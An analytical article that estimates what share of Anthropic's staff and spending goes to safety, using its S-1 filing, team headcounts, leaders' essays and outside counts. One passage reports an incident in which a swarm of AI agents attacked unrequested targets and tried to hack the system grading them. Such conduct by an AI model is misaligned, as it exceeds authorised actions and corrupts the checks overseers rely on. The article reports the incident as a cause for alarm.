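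| Propose policy on embedded outside evaluators | Policy | 15 December 2026 | New |
| Build world-class internal red-teaming | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | Cross-cutting | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose policy on the pace of AI development | Policy | 15 January 2027 | New |
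| Strengthen security across the company | Security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic still plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, and says it will publish more about which alignment goals are effective. It also still expects to be consistently carrying out "systematic alignment audits" by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, although it no longer has the goal that supported this expectation. It considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

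The red-teaming goal shows that Anthropic can set a checkable safety target. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find them. It said that it was moderately confident of success and that a report would compare the two sets of findings. The resulting automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The 2027 interpretability goal has no comparable benchmark.

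### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, presents interpretability as the second of four defences against AI systems that act against human wishes. The others are better training, monitoring combined with public disclosure, and coordination through industry and law.

In the essay, Amodei thought it feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". This goal concerns Claude's behavior, while the 2027 goal concerns whether people can detect problems by looking inside the model. Amodei acknowledged that legitimate concerns would remain even if training appeared to succeed, because a model can behave differently in new situations. He still wanted interpretability as an independent check, but he gave no date for it.

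His view of slowing down changed more. In 2025 he had compared resisting the market to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown might be barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown for other reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He was alarmed by the agents' conduct, not by anything researchers had seen inside a model.

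In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four areas he thought would benefit: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. He still compared interpretability to a brain scan, this time an fMRI. His request for more time suggests he didn't think interpretability was weeks away from catching most problems, but it doesn't contradict the 2027 goal, since finding problems is only part of making models safe.

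In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks, and to advocating regulation. This counts safety work broadly, and he gave no number. He also announced a push to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment, which is no more measurable than "doubling down" was.

### How much time the slowdown would buy

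In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had also delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

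These measures would add far less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI may advance. Repeating the 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week pre-training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. Even the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by only about two months. These figures are all medians from an uncertain model, but they would have to be badly wrong for the delays to add up to the time Amodei wanted.

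In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei did call the wait an experiment and a "first small step". But AI development, the other side of the race he described, has been speeding up. Earlier in November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

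### The scenario Anthropic now seems to assume

The roadmap doesn't mention the three scenarios of 2023, and Amodei doesn't use them to describe his position, but his statements and the company's fit the intermediate one. In January he rejected both the view that AI systems can't turn against people and the view that they inevitably will. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five pillars for judging the company's progress.

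It probably belongs towards the easier end of that scenario. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz considers this inadequate. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, the problem is at the harder end, where Anthropic, in its 2023 document, considered interpretability the most promising approach.

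For the pessimistic case, Amodei also promised that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise goes further than the 2023 plan to sound the alarm but still has no defined trigger.

The later plans soften the 2027 goal without withdrawing it. In 2025, the goal was for interpretability to detect most problems by itself. In the 2026 roadmap, it was to provide some of the evidence for a wider assessment, and Anthropic has since retired even that goal. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible and may well be safer than relying on one, but it is also a much easier standard to meet, because a single interpretability result in a system card satisfies it, however many problems the method missed.

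## Anthropic's total headcount and spending

A promise to put more resources into interpretability is hard to judge without knowing how fast the rest of the company grew. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but it attributes its figures to the S-1, and other coverage of Anthropic's finances supports the later one. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million for the twelve months to the end of September. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. If revenue rose every quarter, then revenue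 in the last quarter of 2025 was between $1.4 billion and $4.7 billion, the figures for the quarters before and after it. Dividing the twelve-month total by $6.6 million gives between 5,250 and 5,750 employees.

The same arithmetic implies that Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees a year earlier, on 30 September 2025, based on revenue per employee of $1.4 million over the preceding twelve months. Given rounding and the unknown revenue of late 2024, the true number could be between 1,700 and 2,400.

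The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year. The S-1 mentions seven co-founders, which is only a minimum for the 2021 headcount.

| Date | Total staff | Yearly growth since the row above | Source | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | At least 7 | | Co-founders in Anthropic's S-1 | Minimum only |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | | The Information | Good |
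| Late 2023 | 300 | ×3.5 | The Information | Good, but rounded |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | ×3.1 | S-1, via EconoTimes | Good, but second-hand |
| 30 September 2025 | About 2,000 | ×2.7 | Calculated from revenue per employee | Rough |
| 30 September 2026 | **About 5,300** | ×2.7 | S-1, via EconoTimes | Good; revenue figures agree |

A reported figure of 1,035 employees in September 2024 is probably too high. It exceeds the S-1's number for the end of that year and conflicts with Amodei's November 2024 statement, reported by Contrary Research, that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year. Contrary Research also gives 1,097 employees "as of 2025", which could be right only for the first months of that year. A reported 5,000 in mid-2026 is plausible, but the September figure is better sourced.

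Amodei also said in November 2024 that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring. If so, the slowdown was brief or mild, because the workforce roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2025. In the 21 months since the end of 2024, it has grown by a factor of 5.6, or 2.7 a year. That rate is slightly lower than in 2023 and 2024, but it means hiring far more people.

To keep the same share of all staff, a safety team would have to be about 18 times as large as it was in late 2023, or 5.6 times as large as at the end of 2024. A team of ten at the end of 2024 would need 56 people by September 2026. For interpretability, the more relevant starting point is April 2025, when Amodei set the 2027 goal. Anthropic had about 1,300 employees then, assuming steady growth between the dates in the table, and its headcount has since roughly quadrupled. An interpretability team that doubled over that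 period would now make up about half its earlier share of staff.

At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. The share of staff working on safety therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic hired these newer employees to do, and much less on how it divided its staff when it published its research portfolio in 2023.

### Research spending and computing commitments

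Working out safety's share of research requires knowing how many of the 5,300 are researchers. EconoTimes, Nolan, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, quote no breakdown by function from the filing. The three articles also give no total for research and development or for safety.

That doesn't show that Anthropic left these numbers out. US accounting rules generally require companies to disclose total research and development expense, so the full financial statements probably include it. But the rules don't require a company to separate safety research from other research, and whether Anthropic does so anywhere in the filing remains an open question. (It also filed a third amendment on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading, so numbers quoted from earlier versions may have changed. The document is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1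 Registration Statement* (2026).)

The table combines the articles' figures for costs by type. Its 2025 amounts for personnel and total expenses are calculated from the growth rates and losses the articles report.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | ×3.8 |
| Personnel | About $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | ×5.9 |
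| All operating expenses | About $3.3 billion | About $17 billion | ×5.1 |

The first two rows combine research with other spending. Personnel presumably includes researchers' salaries, and compute the cost of their experiments, but personnel also covers lawyers and support engineers, and compute also covers answering customers' questions. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost another $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly more than personnel.

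Personnel costs rose about twice as fast as the number of people. Most of the increase, $1.9 billion, was stock-based compensation. Anthropic linked it to headcount growth, but the company's rising valuation presumably contributed too. Spending is therefore a poor measure of headcount. Anthropic could triple its spending on safety staff while hiring very few people, because the shares it pays existing staff could become more valuable.

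Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The company also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

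Future computing bills are far larger, but published totals vary widely. Fried quotes an investor's figure of $637 billion in computing commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Nolan, using the amended filing of 2 November, gives $895.4 billion for all committed spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. The headline of Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) includes the phrase "a $441 billion asterisk".

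These totals probably include different contracts. For example, Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a strict count of binding commitments would exclude most of that amount. Any of the totals is far larger than the payroll. A single equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year, around four times Anthropic's annual pay for its entire staff at the first half's rate.

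### The place of safety in the filing

In the S-1, Anthropic presents safety partly as a matter of governance. It says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake and are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

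Readers of the filing disagree about how prominently it presents the dangers. Fried wrote that Anthropic wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. After a close reading, Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a motive to play these down, but its lawyers also have a motive to list every risk, so neither reading is good evidence about how many people work on safety.

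Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models" (quoted in Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*). Mowshowitz identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The plan is hard to reconcile with the 2023 aim of speeding up safety work relative to capabilities, unless the same AI systems help safety research at least as much as they help capabilities research.

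Some of what Anthropic spends on safety does not appear in a staff count. Franzen reports that certain agreements with outside model evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for some third-party claims. Enforcing its usage rules can also cost it revenue. According to Fried, 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms. Giving up that revenue would be a significant loss, but safety would not be the only reason to do it. Some outside experts think much of this use is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in stopping that.

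### What headcount leaves out

Safety research requires computing power as well as staff. To find features inside a model, an interpretability team runs the model on a huge amount of text, records its internal activity, and trains a second network to separate that activity into recognisable concepts. Alignment researchers have to train a deceptive model before they can study it. Red-teamers may run an AI agent for hours on each of hundreds of tasks. This work takes more computing power as models grow, so a team with a fixed computing budget can end up studying small or outdated models even while it hires.

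Compute made up about 53% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2026, and personnel about 19%. Serving customers may well have used most of the compute, but even if research of all kinds received only a third, that share would have cost nearly as much as paying everyone at the company. Franzen, Nolan and EconoTimes don't report how compute was divided between safety and other work. Without that information, two teams of 50 people would appear to have equal resources even if one had ten times the other's computing budget.

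AI systems now also do part of the work that a headcount is supposed to measure. The closest published figures for Anthropic in 2026 are about code. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) reported that more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into production comes through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. These figures don't measure Claude's share of research, and findings may not have grown as much as code, because researchers also choose questions, design experiments and work out whether a result is real.

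Leike's informal poll of alignment managers suggests a much smaller effect, at least in late 2025. The managers would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies that each person with the tools is worth between 1.1 and 1.3 people without them. The poll is older than Rolfes's figures, and the tools have improved since, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between writing code and doing research.

 

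If AI makes all researchers more productive by the same factor, safety's share of research output stays the same. The share changes if AI helps some kinds of research more than others. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, who each produce one unit of work without AI. If AI triples capabilities researchers' output but increases safety researchers' output by only 50%, safety researchers are still 20% of the research staff but produce 30 of the 270 units of work, or 11%.

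The gap could run in that direction because capabilities researchers can often give an AI agent a benchmark score to improve, while some alignment problems have no clear right answer to check against. Interpretability might be an exception, because it involves labelling and sorting many features, which AI systems can do cheaply and in bulk.

As AI does more research, a team's output depends more on how many agents it can run. Anthropic could then shift effort towards or away from safety by reallocating computing power, without hiring, moving or dismissing anyone.

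## Team sizes that Anthropic and its staff have stated

Team headcounts are the most direct evidence of how Anthropic divides its people, though they leave out computing power. The company rarely discloses them. The only first-hand figure for Interpretability dates from April 2024, and press profiles include two figures for the Frontier Red Team. There seems to be no public figure for the Alignment team.

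### Interpretability

Anthropic's Interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, according to *Circuits Updates* (2024), in which five team members, including company co-founder Chris Olah, described hiring plans. The team had hired 10 people during 2023, had continued hiring in 2024, and expected to keep growing substantially that year and into 2025. The five members estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic.

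If nobody left or transferred, these numbers also imply that the team had at most seven members at the start of 2023, when the whole company had 85. Anthropic then grew about 3.5-fold by late 2023. A team of four would have matched that growth by hiring ten people, but a team of seven hiring ten would have grown only 2.4-fold. The team may therefore have become a smaller share of the company that year, even though it at least doubled in size.

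Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its total headcount for April 2024, but it must have been between the 300 of late 2023 and the 940 that EconoTimes gives for the end of 2024. The team was therefore between 1.8% and 5.7% of all staff that month. If the company grew steadily between those two dates, it had about 440 employees in April and the team made up 3.9% of them.

To have the same share of 5,300 employees in September 2026, the team would need

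17 × 5,300 ÷ (total staff in April 2024)

people. That is about 205 if Anthropic had 440 employees in April 2024, with a range from 96 to 300. Looser inputs give much the same answer. Using the doubtful figure of 1,035 as the upper limit for 2024, and a round 5,000 for 2026, the range is 82 to 283.

A team of 205 would be four times as large as Olah's estimate for the entire field in 2024. The team therefore seems unlikely to have kept its former share of staff, though the field has grown since then and Anthropic can hire good engineers who are new to interpretability. If the team had kept adding ten people a year, it would have had about 41 members by September 2026, or 0.8% of staff. If it had doubled every year, it would have had about 91, or 1.7%, still less than half its former share.

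There seems to be no first-hand figure after April 2024, so it is unknown which of these is closest to the truth. Anthropic says in an undated job advertisement that it is "actively growing" the number of research engineers and scientists on the team but has no openings for research managers. Its research pages list how many posts each team has published but not how many people work on it.

The lack of published team sizes matters most for April 2025, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability". If the interpretability team had kept its share of the company's staff until then, it would have had about 50 members. Outsiders would need a headcount from around that date and another from 2026 to tell whether the team doubled in size.

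### The Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham has led the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to the biography he submitted for a congressional hearing (Graham, 2025). In a Wall Street Journal profile that appears to date from December 2024, Schechner reported that the team had grown to 11 people. Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that it had about 15 researchers by September 2025.

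This is the only one of the three teams with stated sizes at two dates, so it is the only one whose change in share can be estimated. The team grew by a factor of about 1.4 while the company roughly doubled, so its share of all staff fell by roughly a third, from about 1.2% to about 0.75%. The fall could have been anywhere from 20% to 50%, because the September 2025 headcount is rough and Goldman's figure is approximate. The date of Schechner's profile is a weak point in this comparison, but the share would still have fallen if the profile had come out at any time before about June 2025.

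The table shows the same calculation for every stated size. The last column gives how many people each team would have needed in September 2026 to keep the share it had on that row's date.

| Team | Date | Stated size | All staff at the time | Share | Needed at 5,300 staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | April 2024 | 17 | About 440 (300–940) | 3.9% (1.8–5.7%) | **205** (96–300) |
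| Frontier Red Team | Probably December 2024 | 11 | About 940 | 1.2% | **62** |
| Frontier Red Team | September 2025 | About 15 | About 2,000 (1,700–2,400) | 0.75% (0.6–0.9%) | **40** (33–47) |
| Alignment | No figure | | | | |

The red team may well have reached 40, since that would have meant adding only 25 people in a year when the company added more than 3,000. In an undated post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton linked to seven openings in evaluations, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and wrote that the team would keep looking until it found the right people. That is a lot of openings for a team of 11 or 15, but some were for the same role in different cities, and an opening doesn't always lead to a hire.

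It is also unclear whether everyone on the team should count as safety staff. In the biography, Graham describes the job as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". Enhancing could mean getting a model to show the most it can do, which a good test for dangerous abilities requires. It could also mean improving the model's skill at defending software, or making it more capable in general. A strict count of safety staff would include people doing the first two kinds of work but not the third.

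Goldman raises a different doubt, which is that the team is explicitly tasked with publicising its findings as well as testing models. Security experts told her that this publicity also helped Anthropic win business in Washington. Co-founder Jack Clark replied that the main purpose was to produce safety insights, although he expected the work to lead to a far larger market for AI. It would be odd to leave researchers out of the count because their findings are good publicity.

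### The Alignment team

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 after resigning from OpenAI, where he had helped lead a similar team. Data Phoenix reported that his new team would work on scalable oversight, automated alignment research, and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor. Leike said he was hiring. He would report to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Anthropic expected its existing scalable oversight researchers to report to Leike as the team formed.

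None of this gives the team's starting size. Some of its early growth would also have come from transfers, which don't add to Anthropic's safety staff. For example, a nine-person team made up of a newly hired leader and eight researchers already at Anthropic adds only one person to the company.

Other descriptions of the team's work also don't state its size. Anthropic's job advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes the company as "a quickly growing group" but doesn't say how large the team is. When Hubinger introduced the Alignment Stress-Testing group in a talk, he said some of its members were in the audience but didn't say how many there were. Leike's poll in late 2025 shows that alignment work had more than one manager by then. That suggests dozens of people rather than a handful, but it is too imprecise to calculate a staffing share.

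To keep pace with the company, the Alignment team would have had to grow about twelvefold between the spring of 2024 and September 2026. Without a figure for the team's size, the narrow and middle shares also can't be calculated. A single dated figure would not be enough, because the other teams' figures come from different dates. An outsider would need all three teams' sizes from the same month to calculate the shares, and from a later month to see whether they had changed.

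### What leaders have said about the safety fraction

A leader could avoid this problem by stating what fraction of the company works on safety. The closest statement is Amodei's claim in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He referred to efforts rather than staff, so the fraction could include money and computing power.

The known team sizes show how much this depends on a broad definition. Interpretability was probably about 4% of all staff in early 2024, and the Frontier Red Team about 1% at the end of that year. Few people would call either a substantial fraction. For the phrase to be true of all staff, most of the people it counts must have worked in alignment, safeguards, policy, security or safety training. The phrase could also be true of researchers alone. If a third of the 440 employees in April 2024 were researchers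 (a proportion invented for illustration), the Interpretability team by itself would have been nearly 12% of them.

Other statements are about priority. Amodei told Fortune that "AI safety continues to be the highest-level focus". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A large safety staff would not guarantee that a company followed this rule, and a small one could be enough if it had the power to delay a release.

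The Frontier Red Team had only about 15 people, in a company of well over a thousand, but it influenced how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Goldman reports that the team's assessments led Anthropic to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic strengthened its security against theft of the model and added safeguards to block help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

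This is a fair defence of judging safety by how a company makes decisions instead of how many people it employs, but it works less well for research. Whether the red team's warning affects a release depends mainly on who listens to it, while finding out how a model works takes many experiments and people to run them. The 2023 portfolio was a research plan, so the number of researchers matters to it even if a few people can stop a release. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test was whether Anthropic would put its business interests second when its policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. That would be a good test of priority, but a company could pass it and still leave part of its research portfolio unstaffed.

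### People who are hard to count

In April 2024 Anthropic was starting a working group on model designs that would be easier to interpret. It planned to embed the group in both the Interpretability and Pretraining teams, and expected members to contribute to projects on both. The group was to be smaller than the main interpretability groups, so it can't have changed the figure of 17 by much. But even a first-hand headcount can be uncertain when people split their time between teams. If four people spent half their time on pretraining, a team with 17 names would have 15 full-time equivalents.

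Some safety staff don't belong to the Interpretability, Alignment or Frontier Red teams. Holden Karnofsky, an AI safety researcher, joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its "technical staff", and Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is plainly safety work, but a count of the three teams might well leave him out.

The Anthropic Fellows programme causes the opposite problem. It pays outside researchers to work on safety projects for some months, with Anthropic staff as mentors. The fellows add to the amount of safety research, but they may be missing from the 5,300 because they are not permanent employees. If *S* includes them, *N* should too, and both should count them by time rather than by head. For example, twelve fellows who each stay for six months provide six years of work. Added to a team of 20 permanent researchers, they would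 raise that year's total by 60% if counted by head, but by 30% if counted by time.

Outside partners also work on Anthropic's safety tools and testing. Goldman describes a tool for flagging worrying conversations about nuclear technology, which Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. She also mentions a startup that ran independent tests on Claude 4. These partners' staff shouldn't count towards Anthropic's safety share, because Anthropic doesn't employ them. If Anthropic relied on partners more over time, its safety share could fall while total testing increased.

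Product staff are harder to classify, because many of them do some safety work as part of another job. An engineer might build a filter for harmful requests, then spend the next month making it faster and cheaper to run. Any estimate of the safety share of staff based on team sizes misses this part-time work.

Reorganisations can change staff counts even when nobody joins or leaves. In September 2025 the Frontier Red Team was part of the policy division under Clark, while the safeguards team and other safety teams reported to the company's technical leadership. Clark told Goldman that placing it there was a "very intentional decision". A count of policy staff that month would have included the team's researchers, who numbered about 15. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team to the new Anthropic Institute and kept Public Policy separate, which would have removed the team from that count.

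Something similar may have happened with jailbreak research. Leike once listed robustness to jailbreaks among his team's subjects, and the Safeguards Research Team now works on it. If some of the people moved with the subject, the narrow count would have fallen and the broad count would have stayed the same.

New team names also make staff harder to count by area. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, mentions a Cognitive Oversight team led by Samuel Marks. Its name would suit a group within either Alignment or Interpretability. Assigning it to the wrong one would not affect the narrow count, as long as the team was counted only once, but it would distort a comparison between the two. This is a good reason to trust totals across several teams more than figures for any one of them.

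### Arrivals and departures

News reports about people joining and leaving are much more common than stated team sizes, but they don't show how large a team is. Leike's arrival in 2024 and Karnofsky's in 2025 looked like signs of commitment to safety, while two resignations in 2026 looked like signs that this commitment was lacking.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". This general warning doesn't indicate whether his team was growing or shrinking. His departure reduced Anthropic's safety staff by one until someone filled his senior post, though the loss of an experienced leader could have affected the research for longer.

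Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, starting at OpenAI, and had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. State of AI dates the resignation to Tuesday 8 September. Huamani also gives Tuesday for his posts, while Nolan gives Monday. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

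Huamani reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and the company had issued no corporate response by 9 September. Two of its safety leaders replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, whom Nolan describes as the company's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, though he considered the risk from current models low. Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees were more worried.

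These statements are much more informative about the difficulty of the problem than about staffing. Hubinger could be right that the company has no plan even if its safety share has doubled. Coxon's account of the race is more relevant to staffing because it gives a reason Anthropic might favour capabilities when it hires. He also told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His testimony is useful because he worked there, though for less than a year and not on a safety team.

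Coxon's resignation slightly raised the safety share, because it reduced the total staff by one and left the number of safety staff unchanged. Sharma's resignation lowered the broad share by more than that, assuming that safety staff are a minority of the company, but the effect was still tiny because one person is about 0.02% of a company of 5,300. Anthropic added roughly 3,300 people in the year to September 2026, or about nine a day, so one day's hiring could affect the share more than either resignation did.

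Public resignations are also an unusual sample of staff changes. People who leave in protest have a reason to announce it, while people who move to another laboratory for better pay usually don't. Newspapers rarely report the hiring of an ordinary research engineer or a safety researcher's move to a product team. The safety staff could therefore grow during a run of dramatic departures, or shrink in a year when few people resign publicly.

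Departures would be better evidence about the share if Anthropic published them by team, along with new hires and internal transfers. A safety team of 50 that lost 10 people in a year would grow to 80 if 40 joined, but shrink to 45 if only 5 did. Resignation letters and news coverage might not show which had happened.

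## Outside counts of safety staff and evidence from job advertisements

Outsiders have tried to fill the gaps in Anthropic's own figures by counting safety staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated the number of technical safety researchers across the field. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026), a Bloomberg column, estimated the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies. Olson's total for four companies is more than four times the sum of McAleese's entries for the same companies. Six months of hiring can't explain a gap that large, so the two must have counted different kinds of people.

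### Olson's count of four companies

Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of her column. That was 3.4% of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson called her numbers "a rough estimate" and wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to the summary, she did not disclose her counting method or define a safety role. The summary gives no separate figure for Anthropic.

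The combined percentage is of very little use for estimating any one company's share. Olson's earlier column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives the company's headcount in its title. If she used the same number in March, the other three companies had about 9,000 employees between them. The combined share would then be 3.4% if Anthropic had 40 safety staff (2%) and the others had 333 (3.7%), but it would also be 3.4% if Anthropic had 160 (8%) and the others had 213 (2.4%).

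Staff counts for other companies suggest a rough ceiling for Anthropic. Mentat also mentions roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though it is unclear whether these numbers came from Olson. If they did, about 170 people remain for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. McAleese put Google DeepMind's technical safety researchers at 30, and one commenter thought the true number was over 40. Subtracting 30 leaves at most about 140 for Anthropic. The ceiling would be higher if Olson counted fewer people at OpenAI.

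The headcount of 2,000 was probably out of date by then. Anthropic had probably reached 2,000 employees by the end of September 2025, and steady growth would have brought the total to about 2,800 in early February 2026 and 3,100 by mid-March. A safety staff of 140 would be 7% of 2,000 employees but 4.5% of 3,100.

Olson argued that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. Safety workers' share of all staff is weak support for that comparison, because the other 96.6% included salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a quarter of the 11,000 were researchers (an invented proportion) and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety would have made up almost 14% of research staff, which is a small minority but too large to call a rounding error. Her claim could be more accurate for spending than for headcount, since training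 new models takes so much computing power.

Mentat also infers a trend from a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount. One count can't show a trend, and OpenAI's hiring plans aren't evidence about Anthropic's.

### McAleese's count of the field

McAleese listed 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. The entries add up to 629, or 604 without the three organisations that have closed. The total of 645 given under the table is out of date. He estimated 40 for Anthropic, which is more than for any other company and about one in fifteen of the active total. He estimated 15 for OpenAI and didn't list xAI.

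For each organisation, he made "an intuitive guess" based on its team page, LinkedIn, its research and the people associated with that research. For the large companies, he also used their research agendas and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This scope is close to that of the narrow count of interpretability and alignment staff. He listed non-technical work such as policy separately, with ten people each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic, although Anthropic has had a policy team since at least 2023.

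This method should work well for a charity that lists all eight of its employees on its website, but much less well for Anthropic, which doesn't list its teams' members. LinkedIn is of limited help because the title "Member of Technical Staff" is vague. The counts therefore rely most on guesswork for the largest employers.

McAleese assigned each organisation to a single category and put Anthropic under interpretability. His estimate of 40 people covers all of Anthropic's technical safety research, not just its Interpretability team. His category totals have the same problem, because about a third of the 122 people he counts under interpretability are Anthropic staff, some of whom presumably work on alignment.

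### Why the count can't show growth

McAleese estimated the size of the field in earlier years by assuming that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. His model therefore counts 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in every year from its founding in 2021 onward. At the start of 2023, the whole company had 85 people, and its Interpretability team had at most seven.

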